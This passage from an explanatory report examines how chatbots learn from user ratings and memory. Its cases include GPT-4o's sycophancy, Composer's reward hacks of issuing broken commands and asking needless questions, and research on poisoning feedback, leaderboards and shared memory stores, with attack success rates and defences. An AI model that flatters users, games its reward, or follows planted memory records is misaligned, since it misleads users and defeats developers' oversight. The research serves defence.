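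The main limitation is that language models played all the users, following instructions that made them reward harm. The experiments therefore show how such ratings affect training, but not how often real people give them. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, because people who make a harmful choice don't reliably enjoy the result. They argue that a small minority of such users is enough for training to produce the harmful behaviour, and that testing the method on real people in these situations would be costly and ethically difficult. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead their raters on factual and coding questions. That study supports the general mechanism, but not the more extreme behaviour in the simulations.

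### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

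In its first public account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a second account, published on 2 May, it said that besides adding the new reward based on thumbs ratings, it had made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward's check on sycophancy. It also said that a user's stored memories can sometimes make sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

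Several changes that each look harmless can add up in this way. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and a company adds new rewards that each score the flattering answer 0.4 higher. Each new reward takes 15% of the total weight from the main one. The honest answer still scores higher overall after one or two additions, but the flattering answer scores higher after the third. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its own.

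| New rewards | Calculation | Honest answer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.85 × 0.3 − 0.15 × 0.4 | 0.195 |
| Two | 0.70 × 0.3 − 0.30 × 0.4 | 0.090 |
| Three | 0.55 × 0.3 − 0.45 × 0.4 | −0.015 |

Training favours the honest answer when the company tests each reward separately, but it favours flattery when all three are used together. OpenAI's other changes were not all rewards, so this is only an analogy, but it shows why testing changes one by one can miss their combined effect.

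OpenAI also tested the complete update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they were also more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

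OpenAI's trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured whether users approved of the model, and training with the new reward had made the model better at earning approval.

By Sunday, OpenAI had enough evidence to act. It first changed the system prompt, the instructions that the operator puts in the model's context. This was quick and reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

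That version also had problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that the company went back to an update from late March. It was one of the last couple of updates, which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore undid the latest update but left some of the earlier drift in place.

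OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to stop a release, even when A/B tests look good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, consider a trial with volunteers before some releases, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

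### Whether ratings cause sycophancy

Researchers disagree about how much ratings contribute to sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how ratings can cause it. If the people who compare answers are biased towards agreement in a particular way, the reward model trained on their choices will score agreement above correctness, and training the chatbot to earn high scores from that model will strengthen the bias. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that sycophancy arises mainly earlier, in initial training on large amounts of text and in supervised fine-tuning. It also argues that blaming users' preferences draws attention away from developers' decisions.

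Both could be partly right. In the political setting that Williams and colleagues tested, the model was already quite sycophantic, and training on ratings made it more so. Ratings could plausibly have contributed to the sudden change in GPT-4o, but OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a test that separates their effects. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI teams that examined the update reached the firmer conclusion that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

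### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI continued to use signals from users. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the router, which chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each question, trains continuously on live data. These data include how often users prefer a response and when they switch models, as well as measured correctness.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring its answers for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real ones and using the score as a reward. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. These large improvements show that a developer can train against sycophancy once it can measure it, although a model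 trained this way may learn to avoid only the forms of flattery that the score detects.

Averages can still hide serious harm to a few people, as they did in the simulations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a product of this size, a group far smaller than 2% can be very large, though these figures don't show that training on ratings caused anyone's crisis or taught ChatGPT to treat vulnerable people differently. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update, and reported that responses falling short of its desired behaviour in sensitive conversations fell by 65–80%.

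Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than its predecessor. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says it tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. But *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), which describes a system that predicts whether users will return within six hours, warns that this measure can't show whether people return because the assistant helped or because it didn't. For example, someone might return quickly because the chatbot gave them the wrong opening hours for a library.

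### A habit that spread from one version to the next

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces another case of drift through several releases, in which the company's models started putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, and these metaphors became more common with later versions.

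The cause was a reward meant to produce a playful "Nerdy" personality, one of several that users could choose. The reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of mentions of goblins. During training, though, the habit increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without that personality. Some of the models' answers had also become examples for later supervised fine-tuning, so a new version could learn the habit from an older one.

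OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

User ratings did not cause this, but a habit that users reward could spread in the same way. If a chatbot's reassuring answers become training examples for its successor, removing the reward based on user ratings won't undo what the successor has already learned from them. A slight increase in unwarranted reassurance would also be much harder to detect than mentions of goblins, which are unusually easy to count.

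### Cursor's live training

Cursor's live training of Composer, which the company described in March 2026, has a much faster update cycle than OpenAI's GPT-4o did. Each cycle takes about five hours, including tests of the new version. One of these tests is CursorBench, a collection of tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers. Cursor releases the new version to users only if the tests show no significant decline.

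Cursor had already used live training for Tab, a smaller model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Cursor says Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and each accepted or rejected suggestion provides feedback. Composer's larger tasks give fewer and less obvious signals. Jackson and colleagues report that users of Composer 1.5 waited 10.3% less, in addition to the small improvements in kept edits and dissatisfied replies mentioned earlier. They give no margins of error for these three results. Still, the results suggest that frequent training on real reactions can improve a product without obvious damage.

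Most of Composer's abilities come from training that doesn't use live user feedback. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale training on simulated coding sessions, where the model can attempt the same task several times. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, explains that live training can only improve a model that is already good, because people won't use a bad one or give feedback on it. A real user also sees only one attempt, and if the model tries something strange, it can spoil that person's work.

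It is unclear how widely Cursor applies the five-hour cycle. Cassano said the company was releasing new versions every few hours. But according to a support reply in *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026), a thread on Cursor's forum, Composer 2 was not retrained every five hours and stayed the same from day to day. The published A/B results are for the earlier Composer 1.5.

Live training also produced the two reward hacks mentioned earlier, in which Composer issued broken commands and asked needless questions. If a successful attempt scores 1, a failed one scores −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task, an honest attempt scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. Cursor discarded broken commands, so they received no penalty. Training made honest attempts at hard tasks less likely, so broken commands became relatively more common. Once Cursor counted broken commands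 as failures, they scored −1, which is worse than the −0.4 average for an honest attempt.

The needless questions were harder to fix, since a good assistant should sometimes ask what the user means. Penalising every question would have encouraged Composer to guess. Cursor noticed that the share of responses containing edits was falling steeply and changed the reward to stop the decline. Composer 2's release tests check how it handles ambiguous requests and include questions that it should answer without editing any code.

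### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit flaws in the reward, but argue that it also makes the exploitation harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and will notice, so each attempt at reward hacking in effect alerts developers to a flaw.

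*CharacterFlywheel*, which describes chatbots built for social conversation, offers some support. For the twelfth version of the model, a reward model trained on user data scored the new answers higher more than 70% of the time, which suggested an improvement, but engagement fell in a live test with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* attributes this to training too hard against the reward model. The developers made smaller, more cautious changes in the next three versions, and engagement recovered.

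But live use exposed that problem because users' preferences differed from the reward model's scores. With GPT-4o, the two matched in the trial because users enjoyed the flattery. Jackson and colleagues' argument assumes, as they say themselves, that the reward captures what users really want. A thumbs-up records what a person wanted at that moment, but someone asking about a business idea may also have wanted the truth and been unable to tell that the answer was false.

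Programming makes this condition easier to meet. Code that doesn't run annoys its user almost immediately, and Composer's users usually react within an hour of an edit. Even so, a programmer may keep an edit with a security flaw for months, and Composer would get a good score for it. Personal advice is harder to check, because its consequences may appear long after the conversation and have many other causes. The library's late borrower is somewhere in between. The borrower learns of the error at the desk, but the chatbot's training data won't include that conversation unless somebody records it.

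Real users objected to the GPT-4o update within two days of its full release. That supports Cursor's argument, but by then the model had reached a huge number of people. The most vocal users complained, while others had liked the same behaviour in the trial. The somewhat less sycophantic March version had stayed in service for weeks. Public complaints seem to work best when behaviour changes suddenly and looks ridiculous. They are less likely to reveal a change that is gradual or affects only people who welcome it.

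Cursor's examples also suggest that users' reactions are not enough. Its staff discovered the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code. Chatbot developers could similarly track how often their chatbot contradicts users, admits that it doesn't know or gives unwelcome news, and investigate if any of these falls while ratings rise. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious conversations from the training data, because general tests may not contain the clues that trigger harmful behaviour.

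Comparing each update only with the version before it can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose a company approves any update that scores no more than one point below the previous version on an honesty test. Twenty updates could each pass and together lower the score by 20 points. At one update every five hours, this would take just over four days. Comparing each update with a fixed older version would reveal the decline, and keeping several older versions would give the company a better fallback than last month's model.

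An organisation that rents its model can do part of this itself. The library could keep a list of questions with known answers, including some disappointing ones, and test the chatbot on them whenever the supplier changes the model. If the new version starts telling people that their fines will probably be waived, staff can correct this in the chatbot's instructions or stay on the old version for as long as the supplier offers it.

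## Deliberate manipulation of feedback and memory

Some users mislead a chatbot on purpose. A prankster might want people to turn up at the library after it has closed, and a company might want a chatbot to recommend its products. Feedback poisoning means giving ratings to plant false or harmful behaviour through training. Memory poisoning means planting false or harmful records in a store that a model retrieves from.

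The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. It soon began posting offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who had exploited a weakness the company had overlooked. The statement doesn't identify the weakness or establish whether the messages came from changed weights, stored text or something simpler, although people often cite Tay as a chatbot that learned abuse from its users.

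### What an ordinary user controls

An ordinary user can't edit a chatbot's weights or its store, but can influence both.

When users rate answers, they choose the question and the rating, but the chatbot writes the answer. A prankster can't submit "The library closes at 10 on Fridays" as a training example without first getting the chatbot to say it. The company then decides whether to train on the rating. Written corrections give the user more influence. If a model rewrites the rejected answer using the correction, the prankster's false time can end up in the training example.

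A feedback memory may store a user's words almost unchanged. But the user can't choose what other people ask, so a false record does harm only if other people's conversations draw on the same store, the search finds the record for someone else's question, and the model follows it.

### False claims planted through ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests how much an attacker can achieve with questions and ratings alone. It uses two open models with about 7 billion weights each and reports its main results for one of them, Zephyr.

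The researchers phrased their requests so that the model would sometimes make a false claim and sometimes answer accurately. They then approved the false answers and disapproved of the accurate ones. The answers had to vary because nobody can reward a claim the model never makes, and rewarding one it always makes changes little. This variation was easy to produce, with GPT-5 making the false claim in 43% of trials and the two smaller models in 47% and 68%.

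Of the 2,000 training examples, 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public set of ordinary ratings. Some of the false claims described things that don't exist, such as an invented animal. After training the model with KTO, the researchers asked it to choose between the false description and a statement that there was no such animal. It chose the false description 51% of the time, up from 5% before training. The figure was 65% when the poisoned conversations also contained the question the researchers later asked. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a company that relied on such a test would not have noticed the poisoning.

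With two options, random guessing would give a result close to 51%. The weaker version of the attack may therefore have made the model choose almost at random instead of consistently favouring the wrong option. That is still serious damage to a model that had been right 95% of the time.

The attack was much less effective when the model had to answer in its own words. When asked an open question about an invented entity or a piece of fake financial news, the model nearly always went back to its original answer, even when 2,000 of 5,000 training examples were poisoned. False claims appeared in 16% of answers in a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, but few attackers could supply half of a company's feedback.

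Insecure code was an exception. With only the usual 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's open-ended solutions contained the security flaw that the attackers had rewarded. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a behaviour a model has already learned than to make it assert something new. The training data presumably included plenty of code with this flaw, but it did not mention the animal.

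The training method also mattered. With DPO, the model chose the false claim in about 11% of multiple-choice questions and made it in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but 11% is much closer to the original 5% than to KTO's 51%.

Library visitors ask open questions, so these results suggest that a prankster using only thumbs ratings would struggle to make the chatbot give 10 as the closing time, but that someone trying to spread a bad habit would be more likely to succeed. However, the models were small, and the researchers could not test the safeguards that companies apply to the feedback they collect.

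### Why the number of false ratings matters more than their share

In the experiments with fake financial news, honest feedback mostly did not cancel the effect of a few false ratings. The model chose the false headline 34% of the time before training and 73% of the time after training on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones.

Hillel and colleagues attribute this to the poisoned examples all pushing the model in the same direction, while most ordinary ratings concern other subjects and push in unrelated directions. Suppose a prankster submits 100 ratings favouring "It closes at 10 on Fridays", and 1 in 500 of everyone else's ratings concerns the same question (a generous assumption for one town library).

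| Ratings from other people | Prankster's share of all ratings | Honest ratings on the same question |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 20 |

The prankster's share falls to about a ninth of what it was, but the false ratings still outnumber the relevant honest ones by five to one. Obscure subjects are easier to poison than popular ones because fewer people rate answers about them.

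This reasoning assumes that the company trains on all the ratings it collects. If it always trains on a random sample of 1,000 instead, the prankster's share of the ratings does matter, because a tenfold increase in honest ratings reduces the number of the prankster's ratings in the sample from about 90 to about 10.

Similar evidence comes from the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They found that the number of malicious documents needed to plant a hidden behaviour stayed nearly constant as the models and datasets grew, and they saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. Unlike someone pressing a thumbs button, though, their attacker could insert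 whole documents into the training data.

### False votes in public model rankings

Public rankings of chatbots depend on a similar kind of feedback. On LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns millions of these votes into a score for each model, using a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

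$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\xi_A}}{e^{\xi_A} + e^{\xi_B}}$$

Here $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the two models' scores, which the site chooses so that the predicted results best fit the votes. If A's score is 0.4 higher than B's, for example, the formula predicts that A will win about 60% of the time.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied how easily someone could manipulate a vote-based ranking of models in *Leaderboard Hacking*. They added manipulated votes to about 100,000 real ones on 55 models. Many models could rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000 extra votes, or under 2% of the total. With 10,000 extra votes, the largest rise was 20 places. The false votes didn't all have to involve the favoured model, because a vote against one of its rivals lowers that rival's score.

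An attacker can raise a model's ranking using only honest votes, by asking every question in a language that the model handles unusually well. Questions in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd to 18th.

A developer can also enter extra models into the ranking. Suppose B beats A in 55% of votes, so B ranks first. The developer then adds model C, which loses to A in 90% of votes and to B in 70%. If every pair receives the same number of votes, A now wins 67.5% of its votes (the mean of 45% and 90%) and B wins 62.5% (the mean of 55% and 70%). A moves into first place, although voters still prefer B to A as often as before. In the study, adding ten copies of a well-chosen model raised the favoured one by up to 15 places, and combining this with selective questions raised one model by 45 places.

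The number of manipulated votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the dataset's size. LMArena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so 2% would be about 100,000. Honest votes protect a ranking better than honest ratings protect a fine-tuned chatbot, because every honest vote on a model affects its score, while most honest ratings are unrelated to the claim an attacker wants to plant.

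These results come from simulations, because Fleisig and colleagues did not want to disturb the live ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study made with the site's developers, reported that the people running the site knew of no actual attempts to manipulate it.

### Account limits and the detection of false ratings

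A site can make an attack more expensive by limiting what each account may do. Huang and colleagues estimate the attacker's cost as:

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

$N$ is the number of questions or votes the attack needs, $m$ is the number each account may submit, and the brackets round up to a whole number of accounts. The three costs are for obtaining an account, submitting a question or vote, and building a program that recognises the favoured model from its writing.

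In one simulation, moving a Gemini model from second place to first took 696 false votes. The attacker had to ask about 45,000 questions to cast them, because the site picks models at random and the right one seldom appeared. Without defences, the only substantial cost was about $440 for the recognition program. If the site allowed only 50 questions per account, the attacker would need 900 accounts. If it also ignored repeated questions, the attack would cost another $99,000, based on Huang and colleagues' estimate of about $2.20 per question.

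These limits also affect honest users. Huang and colleagues suggest that a site could set the limit at the number of questions a typical user asks, but a limit at the median would restrict the more active half of its users. Most people lose nothing by having to log in, though they may behave differently when they are not anonymous. Checks for automated visitors are less of a nuisance but may not work. In October 2024, Zhao, Rush and Goyal sent 100 automated queries to the live site and got past both of its bot checks (*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, 2024).

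Limiting how many ratings each account can submit probably protects chatbot training less well than it protects rankings, because an attack on training can succeed with far fewer false ratings. If 100 false ratings are enough and each account may submit five on the same subject, the attacker needs only 20 accounts.

A site can also look for people whose votes differ from everyone else's. Huang and colleagues tested a program that calculates how likely an honest user would be to cast the same votes as a given user. It caught attackers who voted at random when their favoured model wasn't involved, but missed those who followed the public ranking in those cases. It could detect these too when the site published slightly altered scores. Larger alterations caught more attackers but made the published ranking less accurate.

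Such a program also flags some honest users. Huang and colleagues set theirs to flag anyone whose votes had less than a 1% chance of coming from an ordinary user, so it would flag about 1 in 100 honest users even if its model of how ordinary users vote were perfect. It would flag people with unusual but sincere tastes more often.

A site can instead change how it counts votes. Fleisig and colleagues gave more weight to wins by models that perform well. With this change, a developer could rise at most 8 places by entering extra models, down from 15, but the average possible rise increased slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. They also suggest grouping questions by language or subject and giving each group equal weight to counter selective questions.

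Hillel and colleagues did not test any defences for chatbot training. A company could look for a sudden cluster of ratings on an obscure subject, or discard ratings from conversations in which the user told the chatbot what to say. It often has the information to do this, since a thumbs rating can include the whole conversation. But these filters would also remove honest feedback from hobbyists and from people who use a chatbot for role-play, and nobody has published how much would be lost.

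### Planting records in a shared memory

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that one user can plant records that affect other users without having direct access to an agent's memory. Their attack, MINJA, works on agents that save past requests together with the reasoning they used, then retrieve similar cases as examples to follow.

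The attacker sends a series of requests that lead the agent to reason wrongly about a particular subject. The agent itself saves this reasoning. When another person later asks about the same subject, the agent retrieves the false examples and imitates them. In the medical tests, the attacker aimed to make the agent look up one patient's records when someone asked about another patient.

Dong and colleagues tested three kinds of agent, for hospital records, online shopping and general-knowledge questions. The attacker sent 10 or 15 requests, mixed with 30 to 50 ordinary ones from other users. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced a false record, and 76.8% of the later test questions on the targeted subject led to the false reasoning. Success ranged from 57% on one set of hospital records to 98.9% for a shopping agent.

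Two of the agents saved every request. The shopping agent saved only purchases that the user judged satisfactory, but this offers little protection when the user is the attacker.

Storing more honest records sometimes made the attack less successful. As the number of ordinary requests rose from 25 to 100, the success rate on one set of hospital records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. On another set it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and for the shopping agent it hardly changed. None of these requests concerned the targeted subject, so they could be retrieved instead of the false records only if they resembled the question in other ways.

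### What happens when the store already holds the truth

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a medical agent whose memory already contained correct records about the targeted patient. They used two models and 50 versions of the false instruction. The table shows how often the agent gave information about the wrong patient.

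| What the store held at the start | Past records retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six correct records | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six correct records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six correct records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Only two of the six correct records concerned the targeted patient, yet they were enough to defeat most attacks. When the agent retrieved only three records, most of them were usually correct. Retrieving more records brought the false ones back into the context, which is a reason not to add every loosely related correction.

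Sunil and colleagues argue that real hospital systems hold so many records that the attack would rarely succeed. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it covers only one pair of patients and an unusual kind of search. The agent compared questions letter by letter, so a false record that mentioned a second patient's number looked less similar to a question about the first. A search by meaning might not have this advantage. The size of the store also matters less than whether it holds correct records on the subject being attacked. A library's store could contain thousands of lines about printers and lost cards but no record that contradicts "It closes at 10 on Fridays".

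Many newer memory systems condense conversations into short facts instead of saving them whole, which also hinders MINJA. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested MINJA against three such systems, each starting with 2,000 honest records. Its success rate was between 1% and 26%, because the systems often dropped or split up the chain of false reasoning. This is less reassuring for the library, because a false closing time is already a short fact and has no chain of reasoning to lose.

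### Attacks that need only one message

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the attack to a single message. One part covers a broad subject, such as health, so that the search will retrieve the message for many later questions. The other part is a short piece of text, found by computer search, that makes the model produce a chosen output whenever it appears in the context. The researchers used a rude refusal to answer as the output, for safety.

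On average, the system retrieved the planted message for 46.5% of later questions on the subject. When it did, the model produced the chosen output 76.6% of the time. The attack therefore succeeded on 35.6% of questions overall, and on 18.1% with a different memory system. Its influence also faded over time, with the system retrieving the message for 61% of the first questions asked after the attack but only 35% across the first 50.

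To find the right text, the attacker needs the weights of the model or of a closely related one. Text made for one family of models did not work on a family that the researchers had left out of the search. However, many organisations build on open models whose weights anyone can download. An attacker who only wants to plant a false fact may not need such text, since models often accept false updates written in ordinary prose.

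*MemPoison* describes an attack of the same name that also needs only one record and is designed to survive being condensed. It succeeded in 77% to 95% of tests on the three memory systems that had resisted MINJA. But the false record takes effect only when a question contains a phrase the attacker chose, so the attacker must also get that phrase into other people's conversations, for example through a web page that those people ask the assistant to read.

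Attempts at memory poisoning already occur outside laboratories. Microsoft (2026) reports that a growing number of companies hide instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When someone clicks the button, the hidden text is meant to add a lasting instruction to their assistant's memory and influence what it recommends.

### Filtering what goes into the store

Filters can screen records before the system saves them or after it retrieves them. The table shows the results and drawbacks of several filters. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, so a perplexity filter rejects unusual text.

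| Filter | Effect on the attack | Effect on honest use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o looks for any risk, hospital records (Dong and colleagues) | Flagged 123 of 135 malicious requests | Flagged 34 of 50 honest requests |
| Same filter, general-knowledge questions | Flagged 29 of 90 | Flagged 2 of 50 |
| Three detectors for planted instructions (Tian and colleagues) | Success fell from 35.6% to 27–30% | Blocked less than 1% of honest records |
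| Strict perplexity filter (Tian and colleagues) | Success fell to zero | Blocked 71.8% of honest records |
| Perplexity filter, tightened from loosest to strictest setting (Wang and colleagues) | Success fell from 88% to 40% | Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 86% to 71% |

None of these filters stopped most attacks in every setting without significant drawbacks. Dong and colleagues also wrote an instruction for GPT-4o that specifically described their attack on hospital records. With this instruction, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 malicious requests on one set of records, but none of those aimed at the shopping and general-knowledge agents.

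Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate record a trust score, based on several automatic checks and a model's opinion. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 records it considered, including legitimate ones, so the memory store stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 records and gave every one a perfect score, although 54 of them were poisoned. The score evidently measured how confident the model was, and a model can be confident in a false record if it is well written.

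A stronger model may screen records better. *MemPoison* includes a test on Hermes Agent, a widely used open-source assistant in which the same model decides what to remember and answers questions. The attack, which planted harmful medical advice, succeeded 71% of the time with GPT-5.4 but only 12% with Claude Opus 4.6, which mostly declined to save the advice. In another test, where separate software did the saving, Claude followed the planted record 88% of the time. The two tests differed in other ways, but they suggest that a careful model protects users more when it decides what to store than when it answers from records already stored.

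This kind of caution depends on the record looking harmful. A model would not classify "The library closes at 10 on Fridays" as dangerous, and a perplexity filter would not flag it as unusual.

### Separating, tracing and reviewing records

Giving each user a separate store prevents one person's lie from directly affecting another person's answers. It does not stop someone who takes over a user's account, as Dong and colleagues point out, or a web page that plants a record through the user's own assistant, as in the cases Microsoft found. Separate stores also have a drawback for the library, because an honest visitor's correction would no longer reach anyone else.

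Per-account limits are weak protection for a shared store. They might slow MINJA, which needs a series of requests, but attackers working together could get around them. The limits do not stop an attack that needs only one message.

Provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from, helps more with repairing the damage. If each record in the store lists its source account and date, staff who discover a false one can find and delete everything else from the same source. The system can also prefer the library's own web page to a visitor's remark when the two conflict. This works only if the system keeps the source when it condenses or merges records, as *MemPoison* recommends. Neither that study nor the others measured how much provenance reduces attacks.

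The most direct defence against false but checkable claims is to check them before sharing them with other users. Sunil and colleagues suggest comparing new records with a trusted database that users cannot alter. The library could apply a visitor's correction at once in that visitor's own conversation, but withhold it from everyone else until it matches the official timetable or a librarian approves it. If 20 corrections arrive each week and each takes two minutes to check, this takes 40 minutes of staff time a week. A service with hundreds of millions of users can't have a person check every correction, so it would have to automate most of the checking or wait until several independent users report the same thing. Waiting also delays honest corrections. If the library starts closing at 5 on Fridays, the chatbot may give the correct time only to the first visitor who reports the change until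 a staff member reads the message.

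## Feedback from a community

A librarian can check a reported closing time against the official timetable, but many corrections can't be checked this way. Suppose the council plans to close Mill Street, where the library stands, to cars, and visitors ask the chatbot how this would affect them. Cyclists would be annoyed by an answer that mentions only the lost parking, and drivers by one that mentions only the quieter street. Both groups would correct the chatbot sincerely, and each would regard the other's correction as an error. A filter that separates universal feedback from personal taste has no category for corrections that one large group accepts and another rejects.

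Some disagreements are easier to resolve. If a second branch closed at 5 on Fridays, visitors might correct the chatbot back and forth between 5 and 6, each right about the branch they use. Recording the branch with each correction would fix this. The argument about Mill Street has no similar fix, so the library needs a rule for combining what people tell its chatbot.

### Who gives the feedback

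Any such rule can only combine the feedback that arrives. If users rate 0.1% of answers, as with Meta's hearts, a million answers produce 1,000 ratings. A campaign group that adds 100 more then accounts for about 9% of the 1,100 ratings. The group may be acting honestly, for example if it used its newsletter to ask members to tell the chatbot what they think.

Ratings can mislead even if users don't coordinate. Suppose 5% of users rate answers ten times as often as everyone else. They supply 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%, of the ratings. If all of them like long answers and 30% of other users do, then 54% of the ratings favour long answers, although only 33.5% of users do. A company that could identify the frequent raters could count each of their ratings as a tenth of a rating. Weighting cannot recover the views of people who never rate, however.

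Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in chats where people bond with the AI, ask for recommendations or work on personal writing. A chatbot trained on hearts therefore learns mostly from those conversations and much less from quick factual questions.

### Averages and agreement

The simplest rule is to average all the ratings and prefer the answer with the highest score. This favours the largest group of raters. Community Notes, which X launched in 2021, uses a different rule. Its users write short notes that add context to posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at its core, which predicts each rating:

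$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

- $r_{un}$ is the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$.
- $\mu$ reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and $i_u$ how readily this user does.
- $f_u$ represents the user's viewpoint and $f_n$ the note's slant. Their product is high when the two match.
- $i_n$ is the note's own helpfulness score, after the other terms have explained as much of the ratings as they can.

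Suppose 80 drivers and 20 cyclists rate two answers about Mill Street as 1 (helpful) or 0 (unhelpful). For simplicity, let $\mu$ be 0.5, $i_u$ be 0 for everyone, and $f_u$ be 1 for drivers and −1 for cyclists.

| Answer | Drivers who find it helpful | Cyclists who find it helpful | Average rating | Agreement score $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions only the lost parking | 95% | 10% | 0.78 | 0.025 |
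| Mentions the parking and the quieter street | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.20 |

For the first answer, the formula gives $0.5 + i_n + f_n = 0.95$ and $0.5 + i_n - f_n = 0.10$. Adding the equations gives $i_n = 0.025$. The answer's slant, $f_n = 0.425$, explains most of its popularity with drivers. The second answer has no slant, so its score is 0.70 − 0.5 = 0.20. The agreement rule therefore selects the second answer, whereas the average selects the first.

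The agreement rule gives neither side a veto. An answer that pleased 95% of drivers and 50% of cyclists would score 0.225 and beat both. The real system also has no record of who drives, so it has to estimate viewpoints from how people have rated other notes, which requires many people to rate the same ones.

This is a problem for chatbots, because an answer in a private chat usually has one reader. If 0.1% of readers leave a rating, the library would have to show the same answer 50,000 times to collect 50 ratings. The rule suits a shared feedback memory better, where one record may affect many conversations, or a panel of people who agree to rate the same answers.

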